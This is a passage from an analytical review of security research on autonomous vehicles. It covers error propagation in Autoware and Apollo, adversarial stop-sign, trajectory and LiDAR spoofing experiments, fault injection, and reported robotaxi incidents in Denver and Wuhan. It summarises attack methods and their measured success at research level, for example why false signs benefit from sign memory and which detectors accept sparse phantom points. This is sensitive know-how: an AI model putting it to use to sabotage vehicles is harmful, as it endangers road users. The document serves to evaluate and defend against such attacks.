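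In the Autoware map, the paths cluster mostly at the other end of the chain, in the vehicle command gate, the control command gate and the external command selector. These packages decide which command reaches the vehicle when, for instance, both the planner and a remote operator have sent one. The action-flow model ends at the motion controller, so it doesn't show this stage. A gate has to have many inputs to do its job, so a cluster of paths there is not in itself a sign of weakness.

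Haque and colleagues also counted 2,274 places where the code checks its data. Of these, 1,789 compare a value with a range or threshold, only 22 test whether data have arrived too late, and six test whether a number is valid at all. The counts don't show how much of the software each check protects, but a range check is a limited defence against sensor spoofing because it accepts false values that are plausible. If localization places the car one block ahead of its true position, as in the earlier example of the wrong turn, the coordinates would still pass a range check.

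The map has serious limits as evidence. The path analysis does not follow a value from one function to the next, so it can't prove that an attacker's input reaches a given output. It may also miss real paths. Haque and colleagues tested 740 places in the code at run time and confirmed no weaknesses, but most of the tests never ran the intended code, so the result isn't evidence that Autoware is secure. They ran no tests on a physical vehicle.

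### An attacker inside the software

In the Autoware study, Haque and colleagues assume an attacker who can already influence the messages inside the vehicle, for example by taking over a component or manipulating map data. They exclude physical sensor spoofing, which Xu and colleagues include. The 482 paths are therefore not a count of sensor-spoofing opportunities, and none of the study's candidate weaknesses would fill a cell in the action-flow grid.

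In the action-flow model's notation, an outside attacker can alter only $z_t$. An attacker inside the software may be able to supply a false state $x_t$ or even a false command $u_t$ directly, without having to keep a phantom car plausible in the LiDAR data for several frames.

Once a false state is in the system, though, it travels over the same topics whoever put it there. A mission planner can't distinguish a false position caused by a counterfeit satellite signal from one caused by a compromised program. The Autoware map is thus relevant to sensor chains, but mainly to the links after perception. It doesn't show whether anyone outside the car could produce the error.

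### Chains that are active only some of the time

Even a link that exists in the code may be idle at a given moment. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe what they call a dynamic context selector in both Apollo and Autoware. When a message arrives, the selector identifies the car's situation, such as following a lane or crossing an intersection, and assembles a sequence of tasks for it. A hand-drawn model shows motorway planning and junction planning as one box, although they run partly different code.

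Zheng and colleagues built a tool that finds the faulty code behind a driving failure. It normally searches only the tasks relevant to the failure. When they replaced this list of tasks with a static call graph, a chart of which functions can call which, the tool became much worse at locating nine real bugs in Apollo. The graph contained alternative versions of the same function and couldn't show which one had run. Haque and colleagues' map has the same limitation because it was also made without running the code.

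Apollo's prediction module is a well-documented example. Its evaluators estimate how likely an object is to take each possible path, and its predictors generate the object's future trajectory. Apollo's *How to add a new evaluator in Prediction module* shows a settings file in which developers choose both according to the object's type and status, such as a vehicle that is in a lane. The evaluators listed in Apollo's *prediction evaluator* page include separate neural networks for cruising and for junctions, as well as a set of cost functions. One of the predictors listed in its *PREDICTION PREDICTOR* page is named "Empty" and gives an object no predicted trajectory.

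Earlier researchers had shown that one of Apollo's neural predictors is vulnerable to attack. Zhang and colleagues point out that Apollo uses that predictor only when the object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise, the forecast depends mainly on the lanes. Apollo also skips prediction for some objects that barely move, and it smooths an object's trajectory before predicting its path, which reduces the effect of small detection errors.

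The same chain in the drawing can affect the forecast differently on different roads. If a false reading shifts the detected position of the car ahead by half a metre on a motorway with clear markings, the forecast may hardly change, because the software predicts that the car will follow its lane. On a road without markings, the same shift could feed into the neural predictor and produce a different forecast.

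The rules can also vary. Zheng and colleagues describe an Apollo bug, fixed in 2017, that made the prediction module forecast a false path for a nearly stationary vehicle. The car behind had room to overtake but stayed where it was because the false path seemed to be in the way. Apollo evidently did make a prediction for a very slow object here. The bug also shows that a prediction error can pass through planning and change how the car drives, even without an attacker.

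One way to include context in the earlier risk formula is to split $q_f$, the probability that an error on flow $f$ reaches the motion controller, by driving situation $c$:

$$q_f = \sum_c P(c)\, q_{f \mid c}$$

Averages over all driving suit random faults better than deliberate attacks. In a hypothetical example, a chain is active in only 5% of driving, and an error gets through half the time when the chain is active and never otherwise. The average chance of an error getting through is 2.5%, but an attacker who can choose the place and time has a 50% chance. A chain that is usually inactive can therefore still deserve attention.

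Neither of the main models represents much of this detail. Haque and colleagues found 1,375 candidate decision rules in Autoware, 1,161 of them in planning. A decision rule is a condition in the code that affects safety-relevant behaviour such as stopping or yielding. The error-propagation graph has only two error nodes for planning, so it is least detailed where most of the candidate rules are.

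### When one model replaces several functions

All these checks depend on separate functions that exchange messages. End-to-end driving replaces some or all of those functions with one learned model, and neither main model covers it. Xu and colleagues excluded such systems in 2022 because they were not ready for commercial use, which is a poor guide to which systems are on the road now. Zhang and colleagues also exclude software built on foundation models, which are large networks trained for general use. Zheng and colleagues say their tool is designed for a different setting from end-to-end systems, since it needs separate modules and access to those modules' records and source code.

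The open systems that researchers can inspect are modular, but a closed commercial system may have a different structure. An analyst applying the published models to a production car would have to find out whether the car has the functions the models show before counting flows.

An analyst can write action flows for a fully end-to-end car, but they would contain almost no detail, because each runs from a sensor through one network to the vehicle's controls. A car with a camera, LiDAR and radar would have three flows and one pattern, and all three sensors would tie for reach. The error-propagation graph has a similar problem. It doesn't allow a direct link from an attack to a physical impact, so the analyst would need at least one error node in between, and the only obvious candidate is a wrong driving command. The conditions for errors in tracking or prediction would have nothing to refer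 to.

Researchers can still test the whole car when it uses an end-to-end model. The taxonomy of system-level attacks includes several on these models, so researchers can show that a false image makes a vehicle fail. But they can't tell from the result whether the network missed an object, misjudged its speed or planned badly around it. Engineers therefore can't use what they learned from one attack about, for example, a wrong position to predict the effect of another attack.

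Some designs fall in between, because the network also outputs intermediate results such as detected objects. If planning receives only the list of objects, the familiar chain still exists inside the network, and an analyst can see where an error appears. But if the list is a by-product and planning relies on other internal values, the network might draw a correct box around the car ahead and still fail to brake.

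Sharing parts of a network creates another difficulty. In *Safety in Embodied AI*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) survey more than 500 papers on attacks and defences for robots, vehicles and other physical AI systems. They note that modern systems often share a visual encoder, the part of a network that turns an image into a numerical description for other parts to use, and that its weaknesses pass to everything that depends on it. They make this point about physical AI in general, not driving specifically. In a car built this way, one error in the encoder could make object detection and lane-finding go wrong together, whereas the action-flow model draws them as separate branches from the camera.

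Autoware already contains a small example of the same problem. BEVFusion, the detector in the table above, is a neural network that can combine camera and LiDAR data. When it does, the fusion happens inside the network rather than in a message between nodes, so neither the computation graph nor a message trace shows how much each sensor influenced the result. Many error-propagation graphs depend on LiDAR dominating the fusion. For a detector like this, checking whether it does requires running the network on altered data.

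## Experiments on how far an induced error travels

The simplest way to find out what a false reading does to a function is to run the function on altered recordings, which researchers call open-loop testing. In closed-loop testing, as *AD²* (2026) explains, the software's decisions immediately affect what happens next. In the notation of the action-flow model, a recording fixes every future reading $z_{t+1}$ in advance, so the command $u_t$ cannot change it. If the software decides to brake, the recorded car still drives on. An open-loop test can therefore show that an error reaches a particular function, but not that the vehicle would then do something dangerous or that fresh readings would have corrected the error.

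### Single functions on recorded data

Xu and colleagues ran two open-loop trials to support the 36 attack vectors in the hardest of their feasibility classes.

The first trial used PointRCNN, a neural network that detects objects in LiDAR point clouds, and KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. With the rest of the scene unchanged, the network placed the car ahead too far to the left, as if it were changing lanes. The researchers suggest that the car behind might then accelerate and cause a collision. But they did not pass the detector's output to a tracker, predictor or planner, and one misplaced box does not show that a false trajectory would follow. They also left creating and hiding moving objects, two effects in the same class, for later work.

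The second trial used ORB-SLAM2, a program that builds a map from camera images and locates the vehicle on it. After changes to the recorded surroundings, the program mistook a T-junction for a stretch of straight road it had already visited, and moved its estimated position there. This result is more useful for the action-flow model because everything after localization would take the false position as input. Again, nothing after localization was running. The program also had no satellite receiver or IMU data to check the jump against. Because the trial tested only camera-based mapping, the LiDAR vectors in the same class still rest on the assumption that LiDAR mapping would fail in a similar way.

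Each trial is a single illustrative case with no success rate. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that quantitative tests and physical experiments would be more convincing.

### Three functions in a row

Zhang and colleagues went further along the chain by linking a detector that fuses camera and LiDAR data to a tracker and a trajectory predictor. They ran this system on nuScenes, another public set of driving recordings, and tried three of their 12 under-explored types of attack, illustrating one case of each.

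| Error introduced | What followed | Last function affected |
|---|---|---|
| A nearby car labelled as a motorcycle for half a second | The tracker dropped the car, and the track that replaced it was too short for a forecast | Prediction |
| LiDAR data one second behind the camera images | The fused detector misplaced objects and missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead | Detection |
| The vehicle's own position wrong by less than a metre | The predictor forecast that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car | Prediction |

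The experiments tested only the middle of this chain. The researchers introduced the errors in software, without deceiving a sensor, and they ran no planner, so the trials could not show how a vehicle would behave. The trials do support the idea behind the error nodes in their graph, that an error can become a different kind of error as it travels. In the first case, a wrong label led to a missing forecast.

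The first result depends on a tracker that discards the old track after half a second. A tracker that waits two seconds, like the one in the opening section, might well have kept it. The one-second delay in the second case is longer than earlier studies of misaligned sensors typically assumed, and the detector is known to be particularly sensitive to late LiDAR data. The third case involves one particular position error, and the paper doesn't report how many others of the same size would have produced a similar forecast.

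### One frame against six

The earlier finding that prediction errors are hard to sustain over six frames comes from Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*. They altered the recorded path of one nearby vehicle by at most a metre, kept the path physically drivable, and measured the distance between the forecast and the path the vehicle actually took. The attacker is another driver and does not deceive any sensors.

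The researchers assumed that a forecast would probably change how the car drives once the average deviation reached 1.85 metres, half a lane width. The table gives their results for one set of urban recordings, averaged over three prediction models.

| | One frame | Six frames (three seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Average sideways deviation | 2.49 m | 0.95 m |
| Average deviation along the road | 6.31 m | 1.55 m |
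| Deviations above 1.85 m | 53.6% | 22% |

In the one-frame test, the attacker's altered path has to spoil only one forecast. Over six frames, the software makes six forecasts from overlapping stretches of the same path. A change that spoils one forecast may have little effect on the next, so the attacker has to choose a path that compromises between all six.

The same experiment gives the best direct support for the claim that prediction can amplify small errors. Even when the path moved by no more than 0.2 metres, 27% of the one-frame deviations exceeded 1.85 metres. However, the researchers used the most damaging small changes they could find, and ordinary sensor noise of the same size would presumably have much less effect.

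Zhang, Hu and colleagues also traced one case through to braking. Another car was driving alongside, and its altered path led the predictor to forecast a lane change. The average sideways shift in the forecast rose from 0.18 metres to 1.27 metres. Apollo's planning logic responded with a deceleration of 12 metres per second squared, more than the software allows in normal driving and more than most road cars can achieve. The researchers reproduced the attack on Apollo 6.0 in a simulator.

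This deviation is well below the 1.85-metre threshold, but the other car was so close that it was enough to make the two paths cross. The 22% in the table is therefore a poor estimate of how often a sustained error would make a car brake. The share could be higher in tight traffic, and much lower on an open road or in the many situations where Apollo doesn't use a neural predictor.

### Stop signs in a closed loop

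Only about a quarter of the entries in the 2022 survey by Shen and colleagues included a test of the whole system. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Wang, Luo and colleagues ran such tests on some of the best-known attacks that lacked them, in which stop signs are altered so that object detectors fail to recognise them. They tested whether a car would run the stop sign, whereas earlier papers had reported how often a detector missed it.

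They argue that answering this requires a "system model" with three parts. The first is the rest of the driving software, including tracking, planning, control and the feedback from the car's motion. The second is the vehicle, in particular its braking distance and camera position. The third is the situation, which covers the speed limit, the sign's position beside the road and the event that counts as a failure, which here is crossing the stop line.

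The team selected the most effective published attacks on four image detectors: three versions of YOLO (a widely used family of fast detectors) and the slower Faster R-CNN. None of the original researchers could supply source code, so the team rebuilt two of the attack methods and used images supplied by the researchers behind a third. One rebuilt attack succeeded in 61.0% of frames, compared with about 63.5% in the original paper for the same setting.

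They then printed full-size signs and filmed them from a realistic angle at distances from 45 metres down to 4, measuring the detection rate in each of nine distance bands. In the simulator, they randomly deleted the sign from the detector's output to match the rates measured on the road. The rest of the simulated driving software consisted of a standard tracker, Apollo's lane-following planner and conventional controllers. The car made ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour (40 to 56 kilometres per hour).

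| Detector | Frames missed, altered sign | Frames missed, unaltered sign | Runs past the stop line, altered sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 66.4% | 0% |
| YOLO v3, first attack | 53.1% | 44.5% | 0% |
| YOLO v3, second attack | 53.3% | 44.5% | 0% |
| YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% | 0% |

The car never ran the stop sign. The middle column, which is not in the paper but follows from its detection rates, partly explains why. The headline attack success rates average all nine distance bands equally, and some of these detectors can't recognise any stop sign from far away. YOLO v2 didn't detect even the unaltered sign in any frame beyond 20 metres. On this measure, an unaltered stop sign has a 66% attack success rate against YOLO v2, and the altered sign raises that by less than five percentage points.

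The remaining effect occurred mostly at distances where it did not matter for braking. At 30 miles per hour, the car needs about 15 metres to stop. In the last five metres before the car had to brake, YOLO v3 still detected one of the altered signs in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker had registered the sign in time.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for the whole vehicle, and the share of runs in which the car passed the stop line rose from zero to around 70% on average. The redesigned attack on YOLO v5 made the detector miss the sign in 62.3% of frames, and the car passed the stop line in 80% of runs at 30 miles per hour and in every run at 35. The original attack on YOLO v2 had a higher component-level score but never made the car pass the stop line, so component-level scores would rank these two attacks in the wrong order.

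The 2023 result is often summarised as a finding that the earlier attacks don't work on a complete system, which is too strong:

- Ten runs without a violation are compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%.
- The zeros count only where the car stopped reliably for an unaltered sign. For YOLO v2, the later comparison includes only the lowest speed.
- The simulator deleted detections independently in each frame, an assumption that probably favoured the car, as it did in the opening section's tracker example.
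- The result depends on hard braking. With the original attack on YOLO v5 at 35 miles per hour, the car never ran the sign when it could brake at 6 metres per second squared, but with a limit of 3.4 it did so in up to half of the runs, depending on the tracker's settings.

Even the last of these results is hard to attribute to the attack. A car braking at 3.4 metres per second squared from that speed needs about 36 metres to stop, and at that distance YOLO v5 detected the unaltered sign in only about a quarter of frames. No runs in the comparison used an unaltered sign at these settings, so some of the violations might have happened without the attack.

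The zeros also don't extend to other objects. The team also tested the person-hiding T-shirt that the action-flow study cites. In its original form, it led to a collision with the pedestrian in 47% of simulated runs on average, and the rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the detector and the speed. The attack that had looked like a purely component-level result turned out to reach the brakes in some conditions. (Here, too, the published table lacks a comparison with ordinary clothing.)

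*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* cites the 2023 result as evidence that an attack that succeeds against a model may still fail against the vehicle, and attributes the failures largely to neglect of the car's physical properties. *Dynamic Deception* (2026), which studies pedestrians whose clothing misleads a car's detector, first checks the detector's output and then uses a simulator to see whether the car comes to a complete stop.

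### The same misses at two speeds

The same per-frame success rate can lead to two different outcomes. Suppose an attack hides a stop sign completely until the car is 20 metres away and has no effect after that. Without the attack, the system could detect the sign from 45 metres away until it leaves the camera's view at 4 metres. The attack therefore succeeds over 25 of those 41 metres, or in 61% of the frames at any constant speed.

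The camera takes 20 images a second, and the software accepts the sign as real after four detections in a row, a setting that Wang and colleagues take from Apollo. The car can brake at $a = 6$ metres per second squared, so from speed $v$ it needs a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

| | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Speed in metres per second | 13.4 | 15.6 |
| Distance needed to stop | 15.0 m | 20.4 m |
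| Distance left when the software accepts the sign | 17.3 m | 16.9 m |
| Result | Stops 2.3 m before the line | Overruns the line by 3.5 m |

(The table treats the sign and the stop line as being in the same place, and ignores the delay before the brakes respond.)

The detector misses the sign in the same 61% of frames in both columns. At the lower speed, all of those misses happen before the car needs to detect the sign, but at the higher speed, the last of them come after the car should have started to brake.

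Once the software has accepted the sign, the tracker keeps tracking it through brief misses. Apollo's tracker deletes an object after six misses in a row (0.3 seconds), so it is much less tolerant than the 60-frame tracker described earlier. Even so, an attack that hid the sign in a random half of the frames would have only a 1.6% chance of hiding it throughout any given run of six.

### Random faults and faults found by search

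Attack experiments use errors chosen for their effect. To find out what happens to errors in general, engineers use fault injection, in which they corrupt data or computations inside a running system and watch what it does.

*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) reports tests of two industry-grade driving systems, one from NVIDIA and one from Baidu. Several weeks of random fault injection found no safety-critical faults. A tool that used machine learning to search for dangerous combinations of fault and driving situation found 561 safety-critical faults in less than four hours.

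Most random errors evidently die out before they matter, at least in these two systems, but the search quickly found 561 exceptions. That number is a count, not the probability that a fault becomes a hazard. For a security analyst, the contrast between the two methods is more relevant than either number, because it supports the earlier point that average odds are a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who can choose the situation.

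Errors in sensor data seem to get through more readily. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) injected camera and LiDAR faults into Apollo, which fuses the two sensors, and some of the faults led to safety violations. A guided search found more violations than a simpler version of the same tool, but for LiDAR the simpler version identified every type of fault that could cause a violation. Few attack papers include fusion, so this is useful evidence that fused perception does not absorb every sensor error. However, the faults imitate malfunctions, and an attacker may not be able to reproduce them from outside the car.

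The effect of an error also depends on where in the chain it occurs. *FaultGene* (2026) flipped bits in the perception, planning and control programs of a modular driving system, with one, three or five faults at a time, and measured how often the vehicle completed its task. Perception faults generally did the least damage, planning faults did more, and control faults did the most. The differences were clearest in sharp turns and overtaking. An earlier set of tests had shown the same order.

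Errors introduced at the perception end did the least harm, as one would expect if each function has some chance of correcting what it receives. A perception fault has to pass through tracking and planning before it affects the steering and brakes, while a control fault acts on them directly. Sensor spoofing also enters at the perception end, but the comparison is only approximate, because a flipped bit produces an arbitrary error, whereas a spoofed reading can be plausible and can persist.

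### Physical vehicles

Small research vehicles allow closed-loop tests with real motion and little danger. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) used two of them in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* and took their measurements from one, a wheeled robot. They describe its pipeline as a single camera, a neural network that picks a target point on the road, and a controller that steers towards it. Each 13-second trial had five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds of attack. They ran ten trials for each type of attack, keeping the track, lighting and speed the same.

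The main measure was how far the steering command moved from its normal average, on the robot's own scale.

| Interference | Average steering deviation | Fall in frame rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | – |
| False markings projected on the road | 0.274 | None |
| Altered images inside the software, simple method | 0.272 | 21% |
| Altered images inside the software, heavier method | 0.419 | 69% |
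| Dropped camera frames | 0.083 | 75% |
| Altered steering target after the network | 0.723 | Under 1% |

Only the projected markings count as sensor spoofing under the action-flow model. The other entries in the table assume an attacker who already has access to the robot's software. The false input from the projection reached the steering command and raised the steering deviation to about 15 times its normal level.

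That chain is very short, though. The robot has no tracker, predictor, map or second sensor, so almost nothing could have stopped the error. The team didn't measure the robot's path or record lane departures or collisions, so it is unclear whether the steering deviation of 0.274 took the robot off the track or corrected itself a moment later.

Interference after the network had the largest average effect, which matches the order *FaultGene* found. But the effect varied so much between trials that the paper doesn't mark the difference from normal driving as statistically significant.

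Dropped frames had little effect on the robot, but they would probably have a larger effect at road speeds. The camera normally takes 30 images a second, and a 75% reduction leaves between seven and eight. At one to two metres per second, the robot moves 13 to 27 centimetres between images, so an old image still shows the road fairly accurately. A car at 25 metres per second would move more than three metres between images.

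*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) avoids the problem of scale by using a full-size car. It compares 72 ways of degrading camera and LiDAR data, such as fog, glare, noise and missing regions. Most are natural disturbances and sensor defects rather than attacks. The researchers first applied them to recorded data, then replayed recordings on the car's own computers to check that the processing kept up, and finally altered the live sensor data while a converted Volkswagen Passat drove along a public street with a 30 km/h limit.

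The team tested both an end-to-end network that steers from camera images and a modular system that detects obstacles with LiDAR and plans around them. Unlike the production cars that other researchers have tested, this vehicle ran software whose structure the team knew, so they could compare the effects of the same disturbance at each level.

Scores on recorded data were a poor predictor of driving for both systems. With the camera network, a low average error could hide brief swings in the steering that made the car unstable. With the LiDAR system, disturbances mainly made the software lose objects, fairly consistently, but the number of lost objects was a poor predictor of whether the car would fail. Wang and colleagues had found attacks with high component scores and no effect on driving. On the Passat, some disturbances that changed the recorded-data scores a lot had little visible effect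 on the road, while others that had seemed mild on recorded data led to lane departures or collisions.

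## Tests on production vehicles and events on public roads

Unlike the team that drove the Passat, outsiders who test a production car usually don't know how its software was built, and few researchers have run such tests. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently misled the sign recognition of one commercial car in real driving conditions. Two later papers, on hiding signs or creating false ones, also reported tests on one car model each, with one attempt per attack.

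### Altered signs and four production cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether such results carry over to other cars. They borrowed or rented four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. Using three published attack methods, they tried to stop the cars from detecting stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. They could not tailor the altered signs to the carmakers' closed software, so they designed them on two publicly available detection models and tested whether they also worked on the cars.

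This gave six altered versions of each sign. The four cars have five sign-recognition functions between them, which makes 30 combinations, and the team ran each one three times.

| Car | Sign it recognises | Remembers a sign that has disappeared | Altered versions that stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| 2 | Stop | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| 2 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| 3 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
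| 4 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

The cars displayed the unaltered signs in every run. Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed all three times and two succeeded all three times, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6% for the same attacks transferred between academic models.

Those earlier rates also poorly predicted which attack would work. The method with the highest rate, 89.8%, did not hide a sign from any of the four cars, while one of the two successes used a method with a rate of only 18.9%. The team had to rebuild all three methods because none of the code was public, but errors in rebuilding are unlikely to explain the results, since two of the rebuilt versions came within three percentage points of their published success rates and the third exceeded its published rate.

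The 6.67% figure comes from counting combinations. If functions are counted instead, one in five was vulnerable to at least one attack, as was one of the two that recognise stop signs. Three failures in a row are also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 63%. Wang, Xie and colleagues reply that the software has several chances to detect the sign during each approach, and that they saw no variation between runs.

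The test conditions probably favoured the cars. For safety, the team drove at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park, in bright afternoon sun. At that speed, the software had about 22 seconds to detect the sign over the last 50 metres, compared with about three seconds at 35 miles per hour.

The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is too high because it counts every car sold by five brands, although the team tested only one model from each of four brands.

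### Signs that the car remembers

The third column of the table refers to what the paper calls spatial memorization, in which the software stores a detected sign's type and location until the car has passed that location, however long this takes. To test for this, the researchers showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there, whereas an ordinary object tracker would typically have discarded the sign within three seconds.

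This makes hiding a sign much harder, because one detection at any point in the approach defeats the attack. A false sign benefits from the same memory, since the software has to accept it only once. Suppose the approach consists of $n$ stretches, in each of which the software could detect and store a sign, and the attack succeeds in stretch $i$ with probability $p_i$. If the stretches are independent, then

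$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i, \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

With five stretches and a 50% chance in each, a hiding attack succeeds 3.1% of the time and a false sign 96.9%. Averaging over the stretches would score both attacks at 50%. When Wang, Xie and colleagues rescored published attacks to account for the memory, some that had rated between about 50% and 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the detection model. They did not test false signs on the four cars, so the false-sign result rests on calculation.

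The table gives little evidence that the memory explains why the laboratory attacks failed. Car 1 has no such memory and resisted every attack, and the only car that failed to display a sign has one. The paper calls the memory "one potential major factor" and leaves the cause open. Another possible explanation is that the carmakers' detectors differ from the academic ones, which nobody outside the companies can check.

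Neither of the main threat models includes a memory of this kind. The error-propagation graph comes closer, because it requires a hiding attack to work in every frame. But its continuity rating could understate the danger of a false sign, since the software might retain a one-second error until the car passed the spot.

The test also covers only object detection, the first step of pattern 1, because its measure of success was whether the sign appeared on the car's display at the right time. A driver whose display omits a stop sign can still see the sign through the windscreen. The results don't show how a car that brakes for signs automatically would have responded.

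### Older and newer LiDAR units

Attacks on LiDAR have a different problem with generalisation, because nearly all the early experiments used the same older unit. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, compared nine models from two generations. Newswise's *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks* describes all nine as commercially available, but a particular robotaxi may not use any of them.

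In a comparison of seven units, the familiar older unit was the only one that the researchers could make report a shape of their choice. Earlier papers on phantom objects had assumed this was possible. The result also makes the longer route in the false vehicle example less plausible, because that route needs a phantom that moves consistently.

Manufacturers added two protections to newer LiDAR units to stop the units from interfering with each other, so any security benefit is a side effect.

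The first, timing randomisation, varies the moments at which the unit fires its laser. Sato and colleagues measured its effect on the sensors, then applied that effect to recorded scenes and ran object detectors on the result. For five detector designs trained on the same recordings, the success rate for creating a fake vehicle fell from between 80% and 100% to an average of between 16% and 34%. The benefit varied much more when they kept one design and changed its training data:

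| Training data | Fake vehicle detected, no randomisation | Fake vehicle detected, average with randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu's private recordings | 88% | 10% |
| Waymo | 100% | 16% |
| KITTI | 100% | 30% |
| Lyft | 100% | 90% |
| nuScenes | 100% | 100% |

The detectors trained on the last two datasets can recognise a vehicle from as few as ten LiDAR points, so even badly scattered false points can make them detect a vehicle that isn't there. Because this depends on the detector, a buyer who knows only which LiDAR a car uses can't tell how well the car resists phantom vehicles.

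The second protection, pulse fingerprinting, helps a unit recognise its own laser pulses. With fingerprints as complex as those the researchers found in one current unit, it reduced the success of fake vehicles by only 3% on average. It was much more effective against attempts to remove real objects from the data. These attempts eliminated about 2% of the targeted points on that unit, compared with between 25% and 91% on three other new units.

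Apart from that unit, the newer models remained generally vulnerable to object removal. The researchers' equipment was poorly matched to one of them, so its low figure isn't evidence of protection. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) still describes existing protections as insufficient to prevent serious failures, such as a missed pedestrian. It classes the removal attack as jamming, so the weakness that persisted most from the older generation to the newer one falls outside the action-flow model.

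These tests used measurements from physical sensors, but the detection rates were modelled and no component ran after the detector. Unlike the traffic-sign tests, they involved no moving car.

### Satellite interference on the road

Outside the laboratory, satellite positioning is the sensor with the clearest record of large-scale interference. ESA's *No signal left behind* (2026) notes that space weather can disturb the signals, and cites reports that malicious interference affected more than 10,000 ships worldwide in the second quarter of 2025, eight times as many as in the first quarter. That figure combines jamming and spoofing, and ships on open water, unlike road vehicles, have no lane markings or parked cars to check their position against.

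The evidence for road vehicles is thinner. In Auto Świat's *Coraz częstsze problemy z GPS w Polsce. Specjaliści nie mają dobrych wieści*, a driver in northern Poland describes a navigation map that placed the car beside the road and at times in a field. At one point, the driver was unsure which way to turn. The error resembles the start of pattern 6, in which a false position leads to a wrong route, but the event doesn't fit any flow pattern because a person read the map and steered. Either jamming or spoofing could produce such an error.

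RNTF's *Highway thieves are spoofing GPS to steal millions in data center-bound cargo* (2026) reports that criminals also spoof satellite signals on American highways. This matters for $p_f$, the chance that someone gets a false reading into a sensor, because it shows that people with a financial motive use spoofing near ordinary traffic. But thieves can steal a truck's cargo without changing how the truck drives, so these thefts provide no evidence about the later links in the chain.

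Zhang and colleagues expect sensor fusion to reduce the effect of a false signal, so an automated car might react less than the Polish driver's map did. But fusion has failed to stop some published attacks, and the public reports don't show how a commercial robotaxi would respond.

### Robotaxis brought to a stop

*Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the best-documented deliberate interference with robotaxis. A man in Denver stops Waymo's driverless taxis with his own car, places traffic cones around them and throws eggs. At least at first, this involves no false sensor readings. Police attribute about 30 such incidents to him since the service opened in September 2026, according to *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* (Stumpf).

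The taxi correctly stops for a car blocking its way. The cones are harder to classify. Tangermann first writes that Waymo's software treats cones as marking a no-go zone, and later that they work by blocking the cameras, but attributes neither explanation to Waymo.

If the first explanation is correct, object detection worked and the planner made a reasonable but wrong inference about why the cones were there. The error-propagation graph has a category for this, based on research in which ordinary objects made a planner brake or detour unnecessarily. If the second is correct, the camera lost its view, which is closer to jamming. The reports establish that the taxis stopped and stayed where they were, but that isn't enough to assign the event to a flow pattern.

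In ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), a passenger says that a Waymo taxi on Highway 101 drove through the cones of a construction zone and then sped up. Nobody has suggested an attack. If the account is accurate, this was an ordinary malfunction that could have begun in detection, in planning or in an outdated map.

Robotaxis also stop for reasons unrelated to their sensors. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, reports that some Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco, and that another caught fire after driving over a lit firework. A driver stuck behind a stopped robotaxi would have trouble telling whether its battery was empty or a vandal had trapped it.

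A larger stoppage took place in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026, when cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped in the middle of the road. AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu puts the number at 100 or more. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) quotes the traffic police's preliminary finding of a system fault, with no injuries.

*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a safety rule that stops the car where it is, and that several following vehicles ran into the stationary ones. But it gives no source for this cause, and FintecDaily wrote in September that Baidu had still not published a cause.

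If the explanation is right, the flow patterns can't represent the event, because every action flow starts from a sensor and this chain started from a network connection. The stoppage would still be relevant to security, because a rule that stops the car when something goes wrong can itself create a hazard on a busy ring road, whether the original fault was accidental or deliberate.

### What the public record leaves out

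No source attributes a crash in any of these events to sensor spoofing. This is weak evidence that no such crash has happened, because it comes from a few news reports and not from a search of regulators' and police crash files. Khan and colleagues cite 617 autonomous-vehicle crashes reported to the US road-safety regulator between July 2021 and May 2024, but that total does not show how many, if any, involved deliberate interference.

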